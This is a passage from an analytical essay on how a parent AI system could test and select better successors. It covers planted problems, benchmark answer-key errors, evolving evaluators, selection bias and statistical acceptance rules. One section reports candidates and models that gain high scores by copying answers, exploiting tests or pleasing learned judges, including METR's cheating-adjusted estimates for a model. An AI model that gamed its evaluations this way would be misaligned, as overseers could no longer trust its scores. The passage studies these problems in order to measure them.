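A parent can rank two systems without a proof, though, and it can find problems that are too hard for it by trying them. Suppose it spends an hour on each of 1,000 problems and keeps the 300 it failed to solve. It gives these to the candidate, which solves 60, also with an hour for each. Finding the hard problems took the parent time but no extra intelligence.

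The parent may have failed some of the 300 problems through bad luck, so an exact copy of it might solve a few. The parent can measure the effect of luck by giving the problems to a copy first. If the copy solves 5 and the candidate solves 60, luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Mahoney is right that solving such a problem shows that the solver is above the group that failed, but not how far above. That is enough for one round of self-improvement, since the parent is the group that failed. In the next round, the successor takes the parent's place and looks for problems it can't solve, so the loop needs a supply of problems that does not run out as the systems improve.

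### Making problems harder

A problem is hard in the *worst case* if every fast method fails on at least some instances of it. It is hard *on average* if every fast method fails on a large share of the instances drawn in some stated way. A proof that P differs from NP would establish only worst-case hardness. A test needs average-case hardness, because the parent must have some way of drawing its questions.

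The difficulty of a factoring test depends greatly on how the numbers are chosen. A random 2,000-digit number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5 about 73 percent of the time, so finding a factor is usually trivial. The product of two random 1,000-digit primes has no small factors, and the known methods fail on nearly all such products.

The difficulty of a subset-sum problem with 100 positive and negative numbers depends on how many digits the numbers have. If they have three digits, a vast number of subsets add up to zero, and a computer can find one almost at once. If they have several thousand digits and the parent has planted a solution, lattice reduction finds it in nearly every list. The hardest lists have numbers of about 30 digits. So the parent needs to know something about where the hard cases are, but this is much less than knowing how to solve them, and it can learn a good deal by running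 its existing methods on small examples.

Once the parent has a suitable way of drawing problems, it can plant harder ones by changing a number. If it replaces 10-digit primes with 20-digit primes, multiplying two of them takes about 400 single-digit multiplications instead of 100, while factoring the product by trying every prime in order can take about $2\times10^{18}$ divisions instead of 450 million. The parent needs no new insight to move to 40 digits. But if the candidate discovers a fast factoring method, longer primes will no longer make the problems hard for it, and the series will no longer distinguish it from later systems that have the same method.

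A more serious weakness is that the series may measure only a narrow ability. A system can gain a new way of factoring without getting any better at programming, and the reverse can also happen. The parent could combine many kinds of planted problem, but they would all be problems that someone can build by starting from an exact answer. The parent would also have to decide how much each kind should count, and no measure of difficulty can settle that.

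### Tests without a wiser examiner

In *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues review attempts to build more general tests from the theory of computation. In one of these, the C-test, the examinee continues a sequence, as in many IQ tests. A random process that favours short programs generates the sequences, and the difficulty of each is a variant of its algorithmic complexity. A very short program can print 2, 4, 6, 8, while 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, needs a slightly longer one. The shortest program also determines the correct continuation, which answers an old objection to IQ tests, that the "right" answer is whatever the examiner had in mind.

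The sequences are planted problems, since the program that generates each one also continues it. But the examiner must check that no shorter program prints the same numbers, which in general means trying the shorter programs. There are about a million programs of 20 bits and a trillion of 40 bits, so guaranteeing difficulty soon takes a lot of computation, though not necessarily the intelligence being tested.

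The C-test measures only one ability, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge. Legg and Hutter's more general measure, proposed in 2007, averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. But more than 99 percent of the weight can fall on environments with descriptions shorter than eight bits, which are too simple to reveal much intelligence. A later test adapts to the examinee's level. When researchers gave tests of this kind to people and to the AI programs of the time, the scores did not clearly reflect the huge difference between the two groups. Evidently, a test can have an objective scale of difficulty and still miss most of what people mean by intelligence.

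Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that human intelligence adapted to a world full of other intelligent agents, which randomly generated environments almost never contain. They therefore think that measuring intelligence may require intelligence, though for a different reason from Mahoney's. The judge can be very simple, but the tasks have to include other intelligent agents, just as a good chess player needs good opponents to show her skill.

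The proposed remedy is to build such agents up in stages. The examiner starts with a population of randomly generated agents, tests them in shared environments, and uses the best ones to populate the next round of environments. In the simplest test, the examinee imitates a program that the examiner has picked at random. Both receive the same string of zeros and ones and give an answer. The examinee then sees the program's answer and receives the next string. If the program reverses every string, a good examinee will fail once or twice and then get everything right. The judge only has to check whether the two answers match. The first generation is very unlikely to contain interesting agents, so starting from nothing could take an enormous amount of computation. A parent that is already capable could instead start with copies of itself.

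Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposed another mutual examination in March 2026, on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT. Agent $B$ holds a conversation with a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of $B$ or agent $A$ pretending to be $B$. It then guesses which one it was talking to. Agent $A$ counts as at least as intelligent as $B$ if

$$P(B \text{ guesses correctly}) \le \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

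where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. If $A$ can also see through $B$'s attempts to imitate $A$, then $A$ counts as strictly more intelligent. The reasoning is that $A$ can do everything $B$ can do, as far as $B$ can tell, while the reverse is false.

This test is attractive for a parent because the agents make up the questions and can ask harder ones as they improve. As in the test with Coke and Pepsi, whoever assigned the partners knows the right answers. But imitation can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with ability. If all copies of $B$ share a secret password, no other agent can pass for $B$, however intelligent it is. Mitropolsky says any two agents are comparable, yet his definition allows for two agents that can't imitate each other. The definition also doesn't account for how long each agent takes to answer. His proof that the rankings are consistent (if $A$ ranks at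 least as high as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ ranks at least as high as $C$) covers only a special class of agents and a modified test in which the judge can consult a copy of itself. He reported no experimental results, so it is still unknown whether the test would rank real systems sensibly.

### Problems that nobody has solved

An examiner can use many people's failure to solve a problem as evidence that it is hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had proved or disproved by August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released the set in September. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and that seemed most difficult from the 652 still open.

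A system solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Even a false conjecture can therefore be solved. Earlier sets of open problems required an object that a program could check, such as a graph with certain properties, so a problem was unsolvable if no such object existed. The creators of one such set estimate that 10 to 40 percent of its problems are unsolvable.

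Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by someone, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

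Astra led by only two problems, but it solved one of them in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck does not explain its success. The test could not rank the other four models because each scored zero. Tests that are too hard or too easy cannot distinguish between models, so a parent may have to mix open problems with easier ones.

Bloom could not solve the problems he chose, which is a direct counterexample to Mahoney's claim that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. Bloom had decades of other people's failures to guide him. A parent more capable than any human would not have those, but it would still have its own failures to learn from.

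Mahoney's point about being only slightly better than the group that failed applies more strongly here. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to existing methods, which everybody had overlooked, may solve even a famous problem. Using 68 problems reduces this risk, but they are not fully independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might conceivably solve all seven.

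Formal proof also adds work that has little to do with finding the solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra length came from a known theorem that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet put into Lean. A successor could therefore find a proof but run out of money before writing it in a form the checker would accept.

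Adamczewski and Bloom add that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding them is harder in much of mathematics. Mahoney's claim is more plausible if it is about problems worth solving. Choosing a difficult problem may take only a list of failures, but recognising that a question will lead to much new research can take as much ability as answering it. A parent can do without such questions if it only wants to rank two systems, but probably not if it wants to know whether its successor will be a good researcher.

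### Answer keys that people write

Many tests of AI systems still use questions and answers that people prepared in advance. Several of these tests have become unreliable for evaluating the best current systems.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from SWE-bench, the collection of bug reports on which the Darwin Gödel Machine tested its agents. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In just over a third of the 138, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. One test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other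 name failed. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the full set. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. The remaining gap was even less informative than this suggests, because all the models OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of that set's tasks were broken too.

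Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, an older Epoch test with known answers. Even so, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account by a marketing agency, says the correction raised all the scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged.

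An answer key with some errors can still rank systems correctly. If the key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a system that is always right scores 90, and one that is right 95 percent of the time scores about 85.5. The gap is slightly smaller than it should be, but the order is correct. The order can reverse if the errors favour one system, for example because the parent wrote the key and made its usual mistakes, or because one system has seen the faulty answers.

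If a test is too easy, the best systems all get nearly full marks and the test can't separate them, even if its answer key is perfect. If the key is wrong in places, scores level off below full marks. Progress seems to stop in both cases, but an easy test needs harder questions, while a faulty key needs someone to examine the disputed answers. The systems being tested may help with this, since an answer that several strong systems give and the key rejects is a good place to look. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two FrontierMath problems and had to credit several models with solutions it had marked wrong.

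METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is short of hard tasks. It estimates how long each task takes human experts, then calculates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that it has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For recent models, a reasonable change in the curve that METR fits to the results can lower the estimate by as much as 35 percent. Longer tasks would help, but timing a person on a 160-hour task takes about a month of that person's work. A more intelligent examiner would still need the labour and money to do this.

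More demanding measurements need better answer keys as well as more tasks. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring the length of task a system completes 99 percent of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to report a length of zero for every system, however capable.

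### Evaluators that improve with the agents

A loop with a fixed test stalls at the evaluation ceiling, even if its proposals keep improving. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this ceiling by improving the evaluator along with the agents it evaluates. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species evolve in response to one another.

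Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of agents that edit their own code. Each entry can contain both an agent that does a task, such as writing scientific papers, and an evaluator, such as a reviewer, that judges the results.

1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges all the writers' papers until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, it edits entries in the archive to produce new ones. It tests their reviewers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
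3. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers and installs the one with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor. If there is a tie, the old reviewer stays.
4. If the reviewer changes, the system deletes every score that the old one gave. The new reviewer judges the stored papers again when the search needs their scores.

The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of the plausible values for a reviewer's accuracy. For a reviewer with $S$ right verdicts and $F$ wrong ones, it is

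$$\text{Quantile}_{0.05}\big[\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)\big].$$

A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers scores about 64 percent, and one that is right on 80 of 100 scores about 73 percent. The second scores higher because 100 papers give more evidence of a reviewer's accuracy than 10 do.

Deleting the old scores was important, because a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents in a control run that kept them. The checkpoints become rarer as the run goes on, for example after 1, 2, 4 and 8 evaluations, to limit how much work is judged again. A run of 1,000 evaluations would then need at most 1,023 repeat evaluations, compared with up to nearly half a million if the evaluator could change after every evaluation.

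Iacob and colleagues compared the method with a similar search that kept its evaluators frozen.

| Task and measure | Frozen evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE programming tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot programming tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, average of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming results are the most convincing, because they come from software tests on tasks that the search had never used. In programming, the loop already had a good test, and the evolving code reviewer added a second assessment.

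Another experiment made the task harder instead of changing the evaluator. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the system gradually enlarged an obstacle in its path. The researchers then tested the reward functions on jumping. All five searches with the growing obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it, and the average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. As with longer primes, the examiner only had to change a size, yet the gain carried over to a different skill. Five searches of each kind are too few to show how reliable the gain is.

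The results for papers are harder to interpret. The four AI reviewers accepted 5, 40, 86 and 31 percent of the best writer's papers, so a paper's chances depended heavily on its reviewer. All four preferred this writer to the one from the frozen search, but one of them came from the Red Queen search, and no human reviewed the papers. The best writer also took about five times as much search as the baseline, although another writer that took roughly as much as the baseline did nearly as well. For proofs, the improvement is only about one standard error if the two averages are independent. A hand-designed prover earned full marks more often, on 55.0 percent of problems compared with 48.3 percent.

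The Red Queen system also tried to correct a bias toward AI-written papers, which the reviewer from the frozen search accepted up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the system collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 percent of AI-written papers and 32 percent of human ones, and it agreed with the human verdict on 80 percent of the human papers. But people had accepted half of those papers, so nearly all of the reviewer's disagreements were rejections of papers that people had accepted. Equal acceptance rates would also be right only if the AI-written papers were as good as the human ones, which nobody established.

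The anchor limits how far the evaluator can drift. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of $Q$ is within $\eta$ of the truth. If the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta .$$

So a replacement can be worse by at most twice the measurement error, but this limit holds only when quality is judged by the anchor's standard. That standard consists of people's verdicts on papers, their marks for Olympiad proofs, and their decisions to accept or reject changes to software. In a post explaining the method, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor ties the evaluator to whatever the existing verdicts can measure. They hope to add other objectives and keep the anchor only as a safeguard, as they did with the AI-written papers.

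An anchor is still useful to a parent, because people have judged far more kinds of work than they can write answer keys for. No answer key exists for writing a good paper, for example, but thousands of papers have verdicts, and the loop can learn from these to judge papers that nobody has read. Once an evaluator agrees with every verdict in the anchor, though, no challenger can score higher on it, so the evaluation ceiling is now in the test of the judge rather than the test of the agents.

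## Whether a better score means a better successor

A parent with good tests still has to decide what the results imply about tasks outside those tests. In recursive self-improvement, one of those tasks is making the next successor. This difficulty came up in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong discussion that began with a proposal to rebuild Lenat's program. One participant argued that intelligence isn't magical, so if people can tell whether a change to an AI is a bug or an improvement, an AI can run a procedure that does the same. Someone replied that people can't do this by thought alone.

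A participant considered testing each new version in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and thought this promising for many purposes but not for recursive self-improvement. The main thing to test in version N+1 is its ability to create version N+2, but that involves testing N+2, which involves creating N+3, and so on without end.

If the line of versions has a planned end, the regress ends there too. The last version only has to be good at its ordinary tasks, so ordinary tests are enough to judge it. But to judge N+1 by how its last descendants perform, the parent would have to build all the generations that follow N+1. If every version makes ten candidates, following N+1 for three generations means building 1,110 systems before accepting it.

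The thread's answer was that abilities correlate, so the parent, version N, can use non-recursive tests. If N+1 needs to program to an exact specification, N can ask it for other programs that N finds hard to write but can verify. N can also ask for checkable insights into questions that N has failed to answer but suspects a more intelligent system could.

Self-improving programs already rely on a correlation between an agent's score and its ability to improve itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which introduced the system of that name, argues that an agent modifies itself by programming, so a better programming score also shows a greater capacity for self-improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the system's recursive improvement depends on this link. The evidence for it is mixed. The system's agents became better at producing working children, but an analysis by He found no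 sign that higher-scoring agents made more valuable edits.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy cites, argued that a line of AI systems could reach superintelligence, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. But he also described a possible "correlation obstacle", in which none of the properties people want to increase correlates with the ability to design better software.

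Another comment in the thread asked how anyone knows that something that has worked 15 times will work a sixteenth, and answered that each test improves a model that predicts the next result. In the simplest such model, every trial has the same chance of success. A system that succeeds 82 percent of the time will pass 15 trials in a row about one time in 20, so 15 passes are good evidence that the true rate is not much lower than that. This inference works if the sixteenth task comes from the same source as the others. The task of making N+2 usually comes from a different source, so the parent also needs some reason to think that the tests measure the abilities N+1 will use for it.

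### Scoring an agent by its descendants

A parent can directly test a successor's ability to make successors of its own if it waits a generation. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which does this for coding agents. It rates an agent by how well its whole *clade* performs, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the machine's name to the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade. Iacob and colleagues, who use the same rating in their Red Queen system, explain that the rating rewards edits that help later agents without immediately raising the score.

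Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 each. Agent B solves 27, but its children solve 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has solved 78 of 180 tasks, compared with 96 for B's clade.

The machine chooses which agent to modify next by *Thompson sampling*, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. For each clade, it draws a success rate at random from those the results make plausible, then picks the clade with the highest draw. In the example, it would pick B about 29 percent of the time before either agent had children and about 97 percent afterwards. It therefore keeps trying uncertain clades but picks A less often as evidence accumulates.

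The machine's best reported score is 56.7 percent, or 34 of 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified. That is higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50 percent, but *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the two systems used different language models. They were also tested on different sets of problems, and a score on 60 problems has a standard error of more than six percentage points. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that rating agents by their descendants works better.

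Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this rating for every agent could do what a Gödel machine does. It could use the rating to choose rewrites instead of searching for proofs. A real system can only estimate the rating from the descendants built so far. The newest agent has no descendants, so its parent has to rely on the new agent's own score.

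### Chess, poker and the choice of weights

If abilities are correlated, a stronger model should usually be better at improving another system. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared improvers of different strengths. The starting system was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with a minimal *harness*, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory. Each improver had ten rounds of up to three hours each to retrain the model, rewrite the harness, or both.

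In some runs the system improved itself, and each accepted version took over the next round. In others, a fixed outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, improved it. A separate controller accepted any candidate that loaded and ran properly, regardless of ability, and measured its ability on four benchmarks. For four of the seven goals, the improver received neither the benchmarks' identities nor any scores from them, so it had to devise its own tests. The table shows how the system's scores changed, in percentage points, when it improved itself under these four goals.

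| Goal | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Any improvement | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | +4.0 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| Using tools | +5.0 | +16.7 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Knowledge | −12.2 | +13.4 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

The system made some progress on each of the three specific goals. In the knowledge run, it first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82 to 85 percent. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised the score to 88 percent. This shows that an updated system could continue improving itself, but not that it had become better at doing so. To test that, Qu and colleagues would have had to let the original system attempt the second step too.

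The stronger models were not consistently better improvers. On science questions in the reasoning run, computer tasks in the tool run and facts in the knowledge run, the small system improved itself more than either outside model improved it. Results were mixed when the improver knew the benchmark and could request its score. The self-improving system led on computer tasks, and Sol led on mathematics. Both outside models led on facts, where the self-improving system fell to 65.6 percent even though it could check its score.

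These results are weak evidence against a simple correlation between solving tasks and improving systems. In the runs without benchmark scores, Sol stopped after little more than one of the 30 available hours and Astra after four to seven, while the small system used at least 24. The difference may therefore reflect persistence more than skill. Qu and colleagues report only one run for each combination. AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.3 points is one more problem solved, and the gain of 2.2 points on computer tasks is two more tasks out of 89.

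All 12 systems that came out of the runs without benchmark scores, including those that the outside models improved, did worse than the original on at least one benchmark. Yampolskiy calls this problem the "multidimensionality of optimization" and asks how anyone could compare two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Suppose program A wins 70 percent of its chess games and 40 percent of its poker matches, while B wins 50 and 55 percent against the same opponents. If chess has weight $w$ and poker has weight $1-w$, A is better when

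$$0.20\,w > 0.15\,(1-w),$$

which means when chess counts for more than about 43 percent. No further games will settle which program is better until someone chooses $w$.

In the knowledge run, whether the new system is better depends on how the four benchmarks are weighted. With equal weights, its two gains and two losses average to an improvement of 0.1 points. If facts count for half and the other three benchmarks share the rest equally, the new system is about two points better. If science counts for half instead, it is four points worse. Even within programming, Iacob and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 does better on a benchmark whose tasks models can't have memorised, while Claude does better on one that tests whether the code is good enough to merge into a project.

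A program that gives the same answers in half the time need not be worse at anything, so Yampolskiy goes too far in claiming that every change involves a loss somewhere. A parent could accept only improvements that involve no loss, but it would then have rejected all 12 systems. It could also keep both programs and use one for chess and the other for poker, as long as it can tell which kind of task it has. If it must choose one program to make the next successor, it could weight each ability by how much that ability helps in making successors. To find those weights, it would need to know which abilities correlate with making good successors, and the thread's answer to the regress requires the same knowledge.

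### The luckiest of a hundred

Even with one task and agreed weights, picking the highest score gives a misleading impression of what the parent has gained. Suppose a parent makes 100 candidates, each of which succeeds on exactly half of all possible tasks, and tests each on 100 items. A candidate's score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the candidates' luck is independent, the highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

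$$50 + 2.5\times 5 = 62.5 .$$

The winner is therefore likely to score about 62 percent. If the parent also succeeds on half of all tasks, the winner would appear to be 12 points better even though their true success rates are the same.

The parent can correct the inflated score by testing the winner on another 100 items not used to choose it. The expected score is then 50 percent, because the luck that made it the winner does not carry over. Testing all the candidates on more items at the start also reduces the inflation, and with 1,000 items each, the winner would score about 54 percent.

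Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible if the candidates differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around a mean of 50 percent, the winner will score about 68 percent on average, and its true rate will be about 59 percent. The parent has found a better system, but about half of the apparent 18-point gain is luck.

A second set of items stops being an independent test if the parent keeps using it to accept or reject candidates, even if nobody ever sees the items. In an extreme example from Lu, the hidden test is one task drawn at random from 100, and each candidate can do only one task, a different one each time. Each candidate has a 1 percent chance of passing, but each rejection helps reveal which task is on the test. A loop that submits all 100 candidates is certain to find one that passes, and that candidate can still do only 1 percent of the tasks.

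### From the test to the job

Lu gives conditions under which a parent can trust a successor it has selected. The conditions account for how many candidates the parent tries and how much the test differs from the successor's actual work.

1. Before testing, the parent fixes the candidate, the scoring method and the number of tasks, $m$. It also sets $\tau$, the gain that the successor must exceed in use.
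2. It sets an allowance, $b$. This is the most by which the average gain in use could fall short of the average gain that the test measures.
3. Both systems attempt the same $m$ tasks, which must be new and independent of one another. For each task, the parent subtracts its own score from the candidate's, which gives a number between −1 and 1.
4. It accepts the candidate only if the average difference, $\bar Y$, is large enough:

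$$\bar Y > \tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} .$$

If the allowance is right, the probability that the parent accepts a candidate whose gain in use is $\tau$ or less is at most $\delta$. Over a whole run, the probability of making this mistake at least once is at most the sum of the $\delta$s. The sum includes the $\delta$s for rejected candidates, because the parent could have wrongly accepted one at each evaluation.

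With no allowance, no minimum gain and a 5 percent risk, the candidate has to lead by more than 17 points on 200 tasks, or about 3.5 points on 5,000. If the parent expects to test 100 candidates and wants a total risk of 5 percent, it can risk only 0.05 percent on each, which raises the necessary lead on 5,000 tasks to 5.5 points. Adding an allowance of three points raises the necessary lead to 8.5.

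The rule is cautious. In Lu's example, two equally good systems compete on 16 tasks, and each has an even chance of winning any given task. The candidate passes if it wins at least 13, which happens about 1.1 percent of the time, although the parent had accepted a risk of 5 percent. The parent will also reject many small but real improvements, and a loop that advances by three points at a time would stop if it needed a lead of 8.5. The parent must not add tasks when the candidate narrowly fails, because the formula assumes that the parent fixed $m$ in advance.

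More testing shrinks only the last term in the formula. The parent has to get the allowance $b$ from something other than the test. In Lu's extreme case, the candidate always wins in the test but always loses in use. If the parent sets $b$ to zero, every additional task makes it more confident in the wrong conclusion. The correct value of $b$ is 2, the largest possible difference, and with that value the parent would never accept any candidate.

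A parent can look at how earlier successors turned out. If ten of them gained between one and three points less in use than on the test, three points is a reasonable guess for the eleventh's shortfall. The guess could be wrong, because the eleventh may get its score in a different way.

### Scoring well without the ability

Some candidates score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. A model may have seen the answers during training or found them during the test. A program may pass the tester's checks and fail on everything else. If a learned judge grades the answers, a candidate may learn to write what the judge favors. Candidates need not intend any of this, because a loop that keeps the highest scorers will also keep those that got their scores by cheating.

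If 99 candidates score about 60 percent honestly and one scores 90 percent by copying answers, a loop that selects the highest score will choose the copier. Fresh questions won't expose the copier if it can copy those answers too. The parent has to keep the answers and the scoring out of the candidates' reach. Qu and colleagues tried to do this by running the evaluation outside the environment that the improver could edit.

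Cheating can greatly change a measurement. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model and counting it as a success may overestimate it. By the lowest figure, the model would be worse than an honest predecessor that manages 15-hour tasks, but by the other two it would be much better. Those two figures are also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable.

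### Failures that go unnoticed

A test also misses abilities that don't affect the score. For this reason, Yampolskiy worries that harmless bugs, which are hard to detect, could accumulate over generations until they damage the system or its judgement of later versions.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied whether self-improving systems notice their own failures. An unsupervised system needs this ability because unnoticed failures can't lead to improvements. The researchers had agents write programs that carry out a task without consulting the agent at every step. The tasks were two arcade games, a survival game, managing an online service's capacity, and compiling a daily report from several apps. Each agent ran its program, studied the failures and revised the code, and kept a new version only if it performed the task better.

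Some agents were also told to write down the assumptions behind their program's rules and to check them at every step. Cao and colleagues then changed the environment in ways the programs had not encountered, while keeping the task possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score. The table shows the share of failures that raised no alarm in programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The simple rule in the last column raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number.

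| Task | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 9% |
| Online service | 64% | 8% |
| Daily report | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0% | 25% |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero. The simple rule would not work for the daily report, because the program can't observe whether its report is correct.

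When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that its programs had missed in Seaquest, the online service and the daily report. Two weaker models could rarely repair the online service.

Codex could also write much better checks. The researchers added a paragraph to its instructions explaining that only a broken check would call it back. In new programs, the share of failures missed fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 percent to zero for the daily report. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the programs written without the paragraph did. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84 to 100 percent of failures on the daily report. Even a strong agent may therefore leave an ability unused if neither the score nor the instructions require it. A parent that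 wants its successor to notice failures has to test for that separately, for example by deliberately changing the environment and counting the alarms.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Kangaroo had only 22 failures, and the 95 percent interval for the share missed runs from 13 to 91 percent. In Seaquest, five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. Cao and colleagues did not try a loop that selects programs partly for how well they detect failures. Such a loop might produce better checks without any explanation.

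They used the recorded runs to estimate how much missed failures would reduce performance over ten days of unsupervised Seaquest, with a change before the fourth day that made the program fail. If nothing called the agent back, the program achieved 35 percent of what it would have achieved without the change. With its own checks it achieved 46 percent, and with a monitor built from records of normal runs it achieved 81 percent. However, that monitor also raised alarms in most cases where a change had done no serious harm. Replacing the agent with one that could repair anything, while keeping the program's own checks, added only one percentage point.

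## Whether a weaker judge can rank work that has no answer key

Much of what people want from a more capable system, such as research plans, business strategies and medical advice, can be better or worse, but no program can check its quality exactly. A parent that wants a successor for such work has to rely on a judge that may be less capable than the successor.

People have long had the same problem judging one another. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. John Hardwig had argued that a novice's trust is necessarily blind because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that she can have her own reasons for thinking that one expert has a better case than the other. If he is right, a person can rank two experts without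 being an expert.

### How a novice can choose

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two approaches. A novice can try to settle a question herself or assess the people who claim to know the answer. Goldman took the second approach and listed five sources of evidence, some of which a parent also has.

A novice who hears two experts argue usually can't tell whether their technical premises are true, but she can notice when one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He puts less weight on speed and fluency, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing more. A parent can get this kind of evidence by asking two candidates to criticise each other's work.

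She can also ask whether other experts agree. A parent can ask other AI systems, though their agreement may be weak evidence if they were all trained on the same data.

Credentials are less useful to a parent. Goldman assumes that institutions certify people for mastering the methods and facts the certifiers consider fundamental. A successor that had discovered that one of those facts was wrong would score lower for it.

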